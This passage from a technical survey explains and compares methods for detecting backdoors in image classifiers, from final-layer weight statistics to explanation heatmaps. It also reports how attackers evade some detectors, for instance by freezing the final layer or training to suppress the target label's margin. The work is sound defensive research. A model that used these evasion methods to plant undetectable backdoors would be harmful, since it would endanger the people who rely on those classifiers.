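An older detector flags a model if one label's final-layer weights have a high enough average. When the head is a single layer, this is nearly the same as HTell with uniform probes, since both depend on the sum of the weights. On CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, both methods found every backdoor in GoogleNet and 97% in ResNet18. In VGG16, whose head has several layers, the weight average found 3% and HTell found 100%. In PreActResNet18, the weight average found none. Yu and colleagues show examples from this network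 in which the target label's weights have a long tail of negative values, which lowers their average.

DFBScanner therefore combines up to 62 measurements of each label's weights and bias. One adds the bias to the sum of the weights, much like the expected logit but without halving the sum. Others include the variance of the weights, their overall size (the L2 norm) and how much their direction differs from that of the other labels' weights. Overall size and a closely related measure worked best in most networks. DFBScanner averages the selected measurements into a score for each label and compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern of clean models. If the two differ enough, it flags the model and names the label with the highest score.

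On a subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. On the full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it detected 97.22% and wrongly flagged 4.19%. It takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. Its weakest results were on CIFAR-10, where it detected 66% of backdoors in a small network with six convolutional layers and 80% in VGG16. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the networks' multi-layer heads, which spread traces of the backdoor beyond the last layer.

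Setting up DFBScanner took more reference models than HTell, 160 clean and 864 backdoored. When the researchers instead compared the models in a mostly clean collection with each other, they found 104 of 108 backdoors across three levels of contamination. Freezing the final layer defeats this method too, reducing detection to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. It also lowered the attack's success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points in these tests, but there was almost no such drop in the HTell experiments, so a defender can't count on it to deter attackers.

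### The largest margin each label can reach

MM-BD examines the whole network and asks how strongly each label can win. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, define the maximum margin of label c as

max over x of [ g_c(x) − max g_k(x) ]

where g_c is the logit of label c and the inner maximum covers all other labels k. The program starts from 30 images of random noise, changes the pixels to increase the margin, and keeps the largest value it reaches. The result need not look like anything, and the defender needs no clean images.

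The researchers expect the target to have the largest margin because the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, while natural features vary. Photographs of birds show different species from different angles, but the sticker hardly changes. The network learns this repeated pattern too well, which raises the target's logit and lowers the others.

They illustrate this with a linear model in which each logit is w_c·x, the weights of label c multiplied by the pixels and summed. Suppose the model classifies all its training images with a margin of at least τ. For a clean image x of source class s and target t,

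w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ

After the attacker adds the trigger v, the target must win by the same margin:

w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities removes x and leaves

w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ

The trigger alone therefore favours the target over the source class by at least twice the margin that training guarantees for an ordinary image. This doesn't prove that the target has the largest maximum margin, because it compares the target with only one other label, and some other label might also reach a margin far above τ. The argument explains why a backdoor might stand out, but experiments are needed to test whether it does in a deep network.

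To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD uses the same kind of test as the pair search by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis. It fits a Gamma distribution to the margins of the other labels and computes p with an exponent of K − 1 instead of K(K − 1). The threshold for p is again 0.05. With ten labels, the largest margin is suspicious only if fewer than about one in 176 normal labels would reach it. Unlike HTell, MM-BD needs no reference models to set this threshold.

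Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of trigger, each applied to images from either one class or all classes. With 30 networks per combination, detection rates ranged from 77% to 100%. MM-BD found every backdoor that changed a single pixel in images of all classes, while Neural Cleanse found 37% of them. However, MM-BD flagged about 13% of the clean networks. The curve for normal labels is imprecise because it is fitted to only nine margins. A stricter threshold of 0.005 removed the false alarms but lowered overall detection from 91.3% to 82.3%.

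A clean model can also have a large margin. MM-BD tolerated moderate class imbalance but flagged clean models when one class had far more training images than the others. In models trained on point clouds, which are three-dimensional scans of objects, it detected seven of ten backdoors and flagged two of ten clean models. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) proposes an addition to existing detectors that steers their search away from the natural features of the label under test. The addition should make the backdoor's contribution easier to see, but it requires a few clean samples.

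When every label is a target, there are no normal margins to fit the curve to. The margins were still much larger than in clean models, so a defender with a threshold from similar models could detect the attack. An attacker who controls training can also lower the target's margin while raising those of the other labels. One model trained this way kept an attack success rate of 96% and accuracy of 89%, and its p-value of 0.34 was too high to raise suspicion. A single pass over the training data took nearly eleven hours with this method, compared with 35 minutes for a complete ordinary training run.

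### Weaker results elsewhere, and the Rayan contest

MM-BD did much worse in the later HTell experiments, finding 32% of the backdoors in CIFAR-10 models and flagging 26% of the clean models, even after the researchers had adjusted its threshold for each dataset and network design. The choice of network cannot fully explain the drop, because both groups used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with patch triggers that worked on all classes. MM-BD found every such backdoor in the original tests but only 8 of 32 in the later ones. The HTell researchers point to differences in the patches' colour, size and position. The groups also trained their models differently, and neither tested which difference mattered.

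The Rayan AI Contest, an international competition hosted by Sharif University of Technology, provides some evidence from outside both groups. Entrants received an unfamiliar model and 1% of its clean training data, and had one minute to decide whether the model had a backdoor. Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025) report in *No Trust Issues Here* that MM-BD reached about 60% accuracy. Their modified version reached 78% and placed second, one point behind the best entry.

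Their main change was to search the network's internal features instead of the input pixels. They resized clean images to 128 × 128 pixels, passed them through the first block of the network, and adjusted the resulting features to maximise the confidence in each label. Starting from features of real images worked better than starting from random ones. They also replaced the Gamma distribution with an exponential one and raised the threshold for p to 0.08.

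Unlike MM-BD, the improved method needs clean data. Nafisi and colleagues also chose the layer and the distribution by trying many alternatives, and these choices may not suit another network design. Even so, the final score came from models the entrants had not seen, with various datasets and attacks. The score suggests that a defender who must choose one set of rules in advance should expect lower accuracy than most papers in this field report.

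### Finding the label that comes second

FreeEagle, like HTell, works on the later part of the network, but it constructs its inputs instead of drawing them at random. According to *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the later layers of a backdoored network have to give the trigger's features priority over those of the source classes. As a side effect, when an input has only source-class features, the network may give the target label a slightly higher probability than other wrong labels, such as 0.01 against 0.00001. This difference varies too much between real images to be a reliable sign of a backdoor.

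The program therefore builds an idealised input for each label. It splits the network near the middle, or around the tenth layer in large networks, and searches for a list of features that makes the later part as confident as possible in the label, with a small penalty for large numbers. It does this twice per label and averages the two results. It then records the probability that each idealised input gives to every other label. The average probability that a label receives from the inputs built for other labels is its score, v. With Q₁ and Q₃ as the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the scores lie, the measure for the whole model is

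M = (max v − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

If the quartiles are 0.001 and 0.003 and the highest score is 0.013, M is 5. The program compares M with a typical value for clean models, set at 1.0 for colour images. It also treats an unusually low M as suspicious, because a weak backdoor can add a second high score when there is already one from a label that is naturally easy to confuse with another. In clean CIFAR-10 models, for example, the scores between cats and dogs are high in both directions.

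FreeEagle compares scores from every combination of source and target, so it can detect triggers that work on only some classes. Fu and colleagues report a detection rate of 89% for such patches on GTSRB, compared with 21% for Neural Cleanse. FreeEagle took about 18 minutes per GTSRB model, while Neural Cleanse took ten hours. With one threshold for all datasets, networks and attacks, FreeEagle detected 65% of the backdoors with 4% false alarms, while Neural Cleanse detected 28% with 5% false alarms. FreeEagle does worse when a model has few labels, because it has too few scores to compare.

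The position of the split affects how easily an attacker can hide a backdoor. Fu and colleagues tried planting the backdoor entirely in the early layers and training the rest on clean data. When they confined it to the layers before FreeEagle's split, the detection rate on GTSRB fell to 44%, but the trigger worked on only about 5% of images. Keeping the backdoor out of only the last layer, as in the attack on HTell, is far easier. Inspecting more of the network therefore makes evasion harder but takes longer.

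*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also constructs internal features for each label, but makes two sets of them. One is meant to resemble the features of a normal model, and the other to exaggerate any abnormality. A "relative competition score" measures how strongly one label's features dominate the output when they compete with another's. The method was designed to resist attackers who make poisoned and clean samples look alike inside the network.

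The HTell researchers compared these methods on the same 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models that they used to test Neural Cleanse.

| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 milliseconds |
| Average final-layer weight | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |
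| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 1.7 hours |

BARBIE had an easier task because it only had to recognise a backdoored model, not name the target. But it also flagged most clean models, so its detection rate is of little use. The researchers suggest that their clean models, trained from different random starting points, varied more than BARBIE's measure allows for. In *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents an attack that leaves the labels of poisoned images unchanged, BARBIE detected only 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 7.3% of the clean ones. The target's score was well within the normal range, so BARBIE had no dominant label to find.

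HTell leads the table, but the results come from its own researchers' collection of models, where the other methods score far lower than in their original papers. An independent test on models from another source would show how much of the lead depends on the collection.

### Detectors that learn from other models

The meta-classifiers mentioned earlier learn from clean and backdoored reference models to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. Meta neural analysis gives all of these "shadow" models the same set of inputs, and training can also adjust the inputs to make the groups easier to separate. The meta-classifier can then classify a new model almost instantly.

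The preparation is much slower. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, it took 32 hours, and they left out their other datasets because of the computation required. A new task usually requires new shadow models, and training them takes a relatively large number of clean samples. The meta-classifier found 83% of the *BadNets* patches in this test, but no more than 10% of the single-pixel triggers, a type it was not designed for, and it flagged 27% of the clean models.

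Universal litmus patterns, which Kolouri and colleagues introduced in 2020, work in much the same way. Training adjusts the pixels of a few artificial images together with the weights of the meta-classifier, so that the models' outputs on those images best separate clean models from backdoored ones. To inspect a new model, the defender feeds it the finished images and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier. This step requires no photographs, but the patterns depend on the models used to create them.

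One-pixel signatures, also from 2020, show the meta-classifier how each label responds to changes in single pixels. The program starts from a fixed image, changes one pixel at a time and records the value that most alters the label's probability. The recorded values form an image, which a meta-classifier trained on such images from clean and backdoored models checks for signs of a trigger. The method needs only the model's output probabilities, but it requires many queries, more than 10,000 for a 32 × 32 greyscale image if it tries ten values per pixel. It may also miss a trigger whose pixels have no effect individually.

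## Explanation heatmaps, and whether they show a trigger that is there

The methods described so far measure how small a trigger can be and still produce a label, or how strongly the model can favour that label. An explanation heatmap, also called a saliency map, is a picture of how much each pixel in an image contributed to one label's score. The number for each pixel is called its attribution. People usually use heatmaps to explain ordinary predictions, for instance to check that a network recognises a harvester by the machine and not by the hay around it. In a backdoored model, a heatmap might highlight the attacker's sticker, depending on how the map is computed and whether the image contains the trigger.

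### Computing a heatmap

The simplest heatmap uses the input gradient. Close to a given image x, the score S of a label is almost a linear function of the pixels:

S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is a small change to pixel i, and gᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel. The heatmap shows each gᵢ, usually without its sign.

Take an image of three pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Pixel 1 belongs to a road sign, and an attacker may put a white sticker over pixels 2 and 3. Suppose the score for "speed limit" is

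S = 2x₁ + 6·max(0, x₂ + x₃ − 1)

The "max" term is a neuron that activates only when pixels 2 and 3 add up to more than 1. With the sticker, the image is (0.5, 1, 1) and the score is 7. The gradient is (2, 6, 6), so the map is brightest on the sticker.

Gradients describe only small changes, which can be misleading. If the neuron's output could not rise above 0.5, the sticker would still add 3 to the score, but the gradient at the sticker would be zero because making its pixels slightly darker would not change the score. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by gradually turning a baseline image, often a black one, into the real image. The method averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In the original example, the neuron becomes active halfway, so the attributions are 1, 3 and 3. They add up to 7, the difference in score between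 the image and the baseline.

Occlusion covers one area of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Blackening pixel 2 or pixel 3 lowers the score by 6, and blackening pixel 1 lowers it by 1. The method doesn't require the network's weights, but it has to run the network once for every position of the cover.

Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the output of the last convolutional layer, a set of small grids that each record where in the image the network found a certain feature. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the label's score over each grid and uses the result as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. The heatmap is coarse because the grids have far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

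### With and without the trigger

Without the sticker, the image in the example might be (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Pixels 2 and 3 add up to only 0.5, so the neuron is inactive and the gradient is (2, 0, 0). The map for "speed limit" is blank where the sticker would go. Integrated gradients from a black baseline and occlusion of single pixels also give pixels 2 and 3 an attribution of zero.

When an image contains the trigger, a heatmap can highlight it, since the trigger causes the output. A clean image has no trigger, so its heatmap can show at most a trace of what the model learned. For example, the target label's score might be slightly sensitive to the corner where the attacker put stickers during training. The example is extreme because a single neuron produces the trigger's entire effect. A real network may spread that effect over many neurons, some of which may be partly active on clean images.

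These two uses of heatmaps are easy to confuse because the calculation is the same. But before an attack, a defender without poisoned data has only clean images, so a method counts as model inspection only if it works with heatmaps of clean images.

### Catching triggers while the model runs

Three well-known defences compute heatmaps for incoming images, any of which may contain a trigger. One of them, *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influenced the model's answer. It keeps every part of the map above 15% of the maximum, then subtracts regions that also support other likely labels, because the map for a face-recognition network may cover both the trigger and the face. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images. If the model changes its answer to the same label for most of them, the region behaves like a trigger. A large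 region might change the answer just by hiding the object, so SentiNet also pastes random noise of the same shape and measures how confident the model remains.

On a face-recognition network with a square trigger, SentiNet caught 99.2% of the successful attacks and flagged 0.3% of the clean images. It did worse on a road-sign network from *BadNets*, catching 114 of 134 attacks that used a yellow flower as the trigger and flagging 19 of 145 clean stop signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the road-sign network's coarser heatmap, which had 12 × 12 cells, so the cut-out region was likely to include parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger.

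*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) also uses Grad-CAM to locate the influential region, but removes it instead of testing it. A generator network trained on unlabelled images fills the hole, and the classifier then receives the repaired image. Februus does this to every image, so a car can still act on a sign that carries a sticker. The defender sets the size of the removed region in advance, choosing the largest that keeps the loss of accuracy on clean test images below 2%.

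In four backdoored networks, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.65 percentage points on GTSRB and by less on the other datasets. A trigger that worked for only 50 of the 170 people in a face-recognition network was harder to remove, and its success rate fell from 97.95% to 15.24%.

*MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) checks whether the map itself looks unusual. It trains an outlier detector on the maps of clean images and applies it to the map of each new image. If the detector flags a map, MISA cuts out the pixels whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean and pastes them onto 100 clean images. It reports a trigger if more than half of these images receive the suspicious label.

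Across hundreds of backdoored models, MISA caught 97% of the images with a fixed trigger and 98.7% of those with a trigger that varied in appearance and position. It also flagged about 14% to 16% of clean images. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately made MISA's outlier detector oversensitive, and on its own it flagged about 70% of clean images. When they left it out for 23 road-sign models and tested every image by cutting out the suspected trigger and stamping it onto other images, detection rose from 97.8% to 99.4% and false alarms rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. Most of MISA's accuracy therefore comes from the stamping test. A defender who has only clean images can't run this test, because they contain no trigger to cut out.

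Maps of the input pixels also miss some triggers almost completely. With these maps alone, MISA caught 94% of images with a 3 × 3 patch and 74% of those with an 8 × 8 patch, but only 0.3% of those with a photo filter and none with a smooth pattern across the whole image. Computing attributions for neurons in later layers raised detection to 94% for the filter and 99% for the smooth pattern, but it also raised the false alarm rate on models without a backdoor from 2.8% to 14.7%.

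### Measuring whether the map covers the trigger

Results like these don't show how accurate the heatmaps are, because a defence may work even if the region it cuts out is far too large. A heatmap's accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows which pixels a network relied on for an ordinary image. One common test removes the pixels with the highest attributions, retrains the network on the altered images and measures how far its accuracy falls. In an early version, many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the test was partly at fault. It leaves in pixels with strongly negative attributions, which the retrained network can still use to recognise the object.

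Backdoored models can be used to test heatmaps because the researcher who planted the trigger knows where it is. If a sticker makes the network call a harvester a fish, the sticker must be the most important part of the image. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used this idea in *What Do You See?* to test seven heatmap methods on 36 backdoored ImageNet models. Half of the models had one target label and a trigger that was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The others had eight target labels and triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture. The square was either in the bottom right corner or in a random place.

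For each of 100 test images, the researchers computed a heatmap for the version with the trigger, ran an edge detector over the heatmap and drew the smallest rectangle that contained all the edges. They compared this rectangle with the true outline of the trigger using intersection over union (IOU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. An IOU of 1 is a perfect match. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by half its width scores 0.33.

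No method was consistently accurate. The average IOU over the 18 models with a single target ranged from 0.31 for Grad-CAM to 0.51 for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a sharper gradient map. Lin and colleagues also replaced the pixels inside each box with the original pixels and counted how often the correct label returned. LIME, which hides random parts of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities, did best on 22 of the 36 models. It restored the label for 86% to 98% of images with the smallest squares and 60% to 81% of those with the largest.

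The two measures can give very different results. For one ResNet-50 model with a small trigger in the corner, the Grad-CAM boxes had an average IOU of only 0.16, yet replacing their contents restored the correct label every time. The boxes were much too big but covered the whole trigger. This helps explain how Februus can succeed with imprecise maps. In other networks, Grad-CAM highlighted only a small area inside the trigger, and the rest of the trigger still caused the wrong answer after that area was replaced. Lin and colleagues therefore consider it difficult to clean images this way.

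Later work changed the ranking of the methods. In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) criticise the earlier scoring for applying one brightness threshold to all maps, measuring a rectangle instead of the highlighted pixels, and ignoring the sign of gradients for some methods but not others. In their version, each method marks its highest-ranked pixels, as many as the trigger contains. They tested both versions on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with two trigger patterns in fixed or random positions. The table shows the average IOU over these eight cases, next to the averages for the single-target ImageNet models of Lin and colleagues.

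| Method | ImageNet, original scoring | CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, original scoring | CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, revised scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

Feature ablation is similar to occlusion but alters a fixed group of pixels at a time. Under the revised scoring, all three methods that hide parts of the image beat those that rely on gradients, and LIME found the trigger almost perfectly. But the revised scoring gives each method the trigger's size, which a defender would not know.

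Grad-CAM's score of zero seems to conflict with the results for Februus, which used Grad-CAM on the same two datasets and stopped nearly every attack. But the networks were different, and Februus removed as large a region as accuracy allowed, so it may have covered triggers that the highest-ranked pixels missed. Kiourti and colleagues also found Grad-CAM less reliable than the Februus results suggest. When they used it to extract the trigger in one road-sign model, detection fell from 100% to 70.7%. Their test was more demanding because the extracted region had to work as a trigger on other images.

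Ya and colleagues also question whether the planted patch is the right standard for scoring a heatmap. They searched their backdoored models for other patterns that produce the target label and found many that worked better than the original, despite lying far from its position. The network may also have learned only part of the patch, in which case a map that highlights only that part is correct but gets a low score. The same effect made Neural Cleanse recover triggers much smaller than the planted ones. When Ya and colleagues repeated the evaluation with six of the alternative patterns, LIME's IOU was between 0.07 and 0.34. They propose training the test models to ignore such alternatives, which would make the planted patch a better standard.

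Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided boxes and thresholds by measuring the correlation between each map and the true position of the trigger. They tested 16 methods on two ImageNet networks, using 100 images with trigger patches such as a smiley face or a strawberry. They compared these methods with a simple edge detector, which finds outlines in the picture without using the network. Only occlusion consistently did better than the edge detector. LIME, the plain gradient and three others did somewhat better on average, while the remaining ten did not. The patches were large, each measuring 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

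*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) sets out criteria for a reliable benchmark and warns that how researchers process the raw attributions, and which of the model's predictions they explain, can make an evaluation less reliable. For a stop sign with a sticker, for example, a map for "speed limit" can highlight different parts of the image than a map for "stop".

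Despite their disagreements, these studies show that Grad-CAM, which SentiNet and Februus rely on, is among the least precise methods for locating a trigger. Methods that hide parts of the image tend to be more precise, but they are slow. In tests by Lin and colleagues, feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16, which would be a serious obstacle for a defender who wanted maps of many images for every label.

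### From triggered images to clean ones

If heatmaps often miss a large sticker that determines the model's answer, they are less likely to reveal the much fainter trace that a backdoor may leave on clean images. The poor results above weaken the case for inspecting a model with heatmaps, but they don't rule it out. An inspector only needs the maps for the target label to differ consistently from those for other labels, and even maps too imprecise to outline the trigger could show such a difference.

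Perfect results on triggered images would not prove that the maps are useful on clean ones either. In the three-pixel example, the gradient map was correct with the sticker and blank without it. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that methods that analyse a dataset cannot discover a backdoor unless the data already contain the trigger. That claim is too strong for gradients, which describe what would happen if a pixel changed. A map of a clean image could show that the score for "speed limit" is sensitive to an empty corner, and an inspector might find that suspicious.

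Earlier work suggests that such a trace could exist but might be weak. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. If these neurons behave like the one in the example, they contribute nothing to the gradient on a clean image. But Shen and colleagues found that the target label tends to have a fairly high logit even on clean images, so some effect of the poisoning remains when the trigger is absent. An attacker may also try to hide the trace, since Lin and colleagues note that people can build models whose explanations highlight irrelevant regions.

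The only way to find out whether the trace is strong enough to use is to run an experiment on clean images that compares the heatmaps for every label in models with and without a backdoor, as Huang and colleagues did with NeuronInspect.

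## Heatmaps for every label on clean images: NeuronInspect

Huang and colleagues designed NeuronInspect to find a backdoor without triggered images or reconstructing the trigger, and described it as the first effective method of this kind. The defender computes a heatmap of each clean image for every label. The target label's heatmaps should look different from the others because the same trigger appears in every poisoned image, while natural features vary. The target label's margin stands out in MM-BD for much the same reason. If the trigger is also always in the same place, the model learns to associate that area with the target label.

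### Computing the maps

The method starts from the input gradient and changes it in two ways. First, it uses each label's logit instead of its probability, because a label's probability can also rise when another label's logit falls. For example, smudging the word "stop" on a picture of a stop sign lowers the "stop" logit and so raises the probability of "speed limit". A heatmap based on the probability of "speed limit" would therefore partly show the stop sign. Using logits leaves out this indirect effect.

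The method also discards negative gradients as it works backwards from the logit to the pixels, passing on only the positive values at each layer. Suppose a logit equals three times the output of neuron A minus twice the output of neuron B, and brightening a pixel by one unit raises both outputs by one. The true gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, but the method drops neuron B's negative contribution, so the map shows 3. Huang and colleagues call the result "rectified saliency". It highlights pixels that raise the logit along some path through the network, even if they also lower it along another.

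Neither change can recover a neuron that is inactive on clean images, like the one in the three-pixel example. The method works only if the trigger affects the gradients of clean images.

### Small and compact maps

The program reduces the maps for each label to three numbers, and Huang and colleagues expect all three to be unusually low for the target. They call the first "sparseness". It is the L1 norm of the map M, the sum of its values without their signs:

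sparseness = Σ |Mᵢⱼ|

If the target's map highlights only the trigger, most of its values are near zero and the sum is small. "Smoothness" is the L1 norm of the map's Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours. In its most common form, the Laplacian at a pixel is the sum of the values above, below, left and right of it, minus four times its own value. Here are two maps with four bright pixels each:

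```
Compact        Scattered
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 1 0 1 0
0 0 1 1 0      0 0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 0      0 1 0 1 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
```

Both maps have an L1 norm of 4. In the compact map, each bright pixel has two bright neighbours, so its Laplacian is 2 − 4 = −2. The four bright pixels contribute 8 and the eight dark pixels beside them contribute 1 each, for a total of 16. In the scattered map, each bright pixel has a Laplacian of −4, so the four contribute 16, and the dark pixels around them add another 16, for a total of 32. A patch should therefore score lower than the broken outline of an object.

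The names are confusing because "sparseness" measures how full the map is and "smoothness" measures how rough it is. Huang and colleagues write that the target's map should be "least sparse", yet they test for a small norm, which most people would call sparse. In a poster on the method, they describe the target's map as "sparse, centralized and unique", which fits the formulas better.

Both scores also depend on how bright the map is, so doubling every value doubles both. Four pixels with a value of 3 have a norm of 12, while ten pixels with a value of 1 have a norm of 10. A strong response to a small trigger can therefore score higher than a weak response spread over the whole image, even though the test relies on the small trigger scoring lower. Rescaling every map to the same maximum would prevent this, but Huang and colleagues don't mention doing so.

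### What the XOR counts

"Persistence" is meant to show whether a label's map stays the same from one image to the next. The program first applies a threshold T, which turns each value into 1 (bright) or 0 (dark). It then combines the maps of k images with the exclusive-or operation XOR, written ⊕, and adds up the result:

persistence = Σ [T(M₁) ⊕ T(M₂) ⊕ … ⊕ T(Mₖ)]

For two maps, XOR gives 1 wherever they differ, so the sum counts the mismatches. With more maps, it gives 1 wherever an odd number of them are bright. If nᵢⱼ is the number of maps in which a pixel is bright, then

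persistence = Σ (nᵢⱼ mod 2)

The score therefore measures parity, whether a count is odd or even. Take a row of four pixels:

| | Target label | Ordinary label |
|---|---|---|
| Map of image 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Map of image 2 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Map of image 3 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 |
| XOR of images 1 and 2 | 0 0 0 0 (score 0) | 1 1 0 1 (score 3) |
| XOR of all three | 0 0 1 1 (score 2) | 1 0 1 1 (score 3) |

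Identical maps cancel in pairs, so an odd number of them leaves one copy of the map. With an odd number of images, a perfectly stable map therefore gets a low score only if it has few bright pixels. A map that exactly covered a 14 × 14 trigger in every image would score 0 with four images and 196 with five. Maps that change between images can also score 0, as 1000, 1000, 0111 and 0111 do, although the last two are the inverse of the first two.

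Using more images makes the measure more sensitive to noise. If a pixel is bright in each map with probability p, independently of the other maps, the chance that it counts is

[1 − (1 − 2p)ᵏ] / 2

With two images, this is 18% for a pixel that is bright a tenth of the time and 50% for one that is bright half the time. With ten images, the figures are 45% and 50%, so the score barely distinguishes a slightly unstable map from a completely unstable one. Comparing the maps in pairs and averaging the mismatches would avoid these problems. Huang and colleagues don't give the threshold or the number of images, though their poster mentions a few clean examples.

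### Adding the features together

The score for each label is a weighted sum:

score = λ₁·sparseness + λ₂·smoothness + λ₃·persistence

NeuronInspect then computes the same kind of anomaly index as Neural Cleanse and flags labels that are more than 2 units below the median. Adding the features can expose a label that none of them would expose alone. In this invented example, both features have a weight of 1:

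| | Target | A | B | C | D | Target's anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Feature 2 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Sum | 12 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 5.4 |

The target label has the lowest value for both features, but the other labels vary too much for it to stand out on either one. Their differences largely cancel out when the features are summed. Real features may not cancel as much, and the result depends on the weights.

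Huang and colleagues used weights of 0.1, 1 and 1 for MNIST and 1, 1 and 10 for GTSRB, in the order of the formula. Multiplying all three weights by the same number doesn't change the anomaly index, so the GTSRB weights are equivalent to 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The two settings therefore differ only in smoothness, which counts ten times as much on MNIST relative to the other two weights. They don't explain how they chose the weights, and a defender with an unfamiliar model would have to guess.

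A later version of the method, with very different settings, is part of TrojanZoo, an open platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, *TrojanZoo*, 2020). Its default weights are 0.00001, 0.00001 and 1, and its default threshold is 0, according to the *model inspection* documentation for trojanvision, the platform's image software. Relative to persistence, the other two features are weighted 10,000 times less than in the original GTSRB settings. Differences in scale may explain part of this, because gradients are 255 times larger when pixel values run from 0 to 1 than when they run from 0 to 255. Persistence is a count of pixels, so rescaling does not affect it as long as the threshold is rescaled too.

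### Results on digits and road signs

For MNIST, Huang and colleagues reported results for one clean network and four backdoored networks, each with a trigger of a different size. The target was always the digit 5, and 1% of the training images carried the trigger. The anomaly index was 1.77 for the clean network, 3.64 for a single-pixel trigger, and between 6.05 and 6.67 for square triggers of 2 × 2 to 4 × 4 pixels. NeuronInspect identified the correct target in all four backdoored networks.

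The GTSRB test used 20 backdoored networks, one for each combination of two trigger patterns, two image corners and five trigger sizes. The target was always label 20. The table gives the range of indices across the four networks for each trigger size.

| Trigger size | Neural Cleanse: index | Neural Cleanse: target flagged | NeuronInspect: index | NeuronInspect: target flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
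| No backdoor | 1.42 | – | 1.34 | – |
| 6 × 6 | 2.43–2.82 | 4 of 4 | 3.04–3.21 | 4 of 4 |
| 8 × 8 | 2.59–2.97 | 4 of 4 | 3.75–4.03 | 4 of 4 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.11–2.88 | 4 of 4 | 3.79–4.02 | 4 of 4 |
| 12 × 12 | 1.77–2.44 | 1 of 4 | 3.67–3.80 | 4 of 4 |
| 14 × 14 | 1.42–1.89 | 0 of 4 | 3.54–3.66 | 4 of 4 |

NeuronInspect never flagged a wrong label. Neural Cleanse flagged wrong labels in four networks, and in two of these, both with 12 × 12 triggers, it flagged only wrong labels. Huang and colleagues explain that a large trigger is hard to reconstruct because it overlaps the sign, and that NeuronInspect avoids this problem because it doesn't reconstruct anything.

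Huang and colleagues also planted a faint trigger that covered the whole image at 10% opacity. NeuronInspect detected it with an index of 2.24, while Neural Cleanse gave an index of 1.44. This is the least secure of NeuronInspect's successes, because it rests on one network and the index is just above the threshold. The trigger is neither small nor compact, so the persistence feature may be why NeuronInspect detected it, but they don't report the separate features for this network.

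In another test, several triggers in different corners led to the same label. Both methods detected the backdoor, but Neural Cleanse's index dropped sharply as the number of triggers increased, while NeuronInspect's stayed fairly high.

NeuronInspect was also about ten times as fast as Neural Cleanse. On the same graphics card, it took 54 seconds for a GTSRB network, compared with 557 seconds for Neural Cleanse. For MNIST, the times were 3.8 and 44 seconds. A heatmap takes one backward pass through the network, while a trigger search repeats such passes many times for each label. NeuronInspect needs separate maps for every label, so its running time also grows with the number of labels.

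### Which feature does the work

Huang and colleagues then tested the features separately on a GTSRB network. The combined index is the same as for the network with the 8 × 8 trigger in the bottom right corner, so this is probably that network.

| Features | Anomaly index | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.03 | 20 |
| Persistence only | 2.90 | 20, 26, 12 |
| Sparseness only | 1.73 | none |
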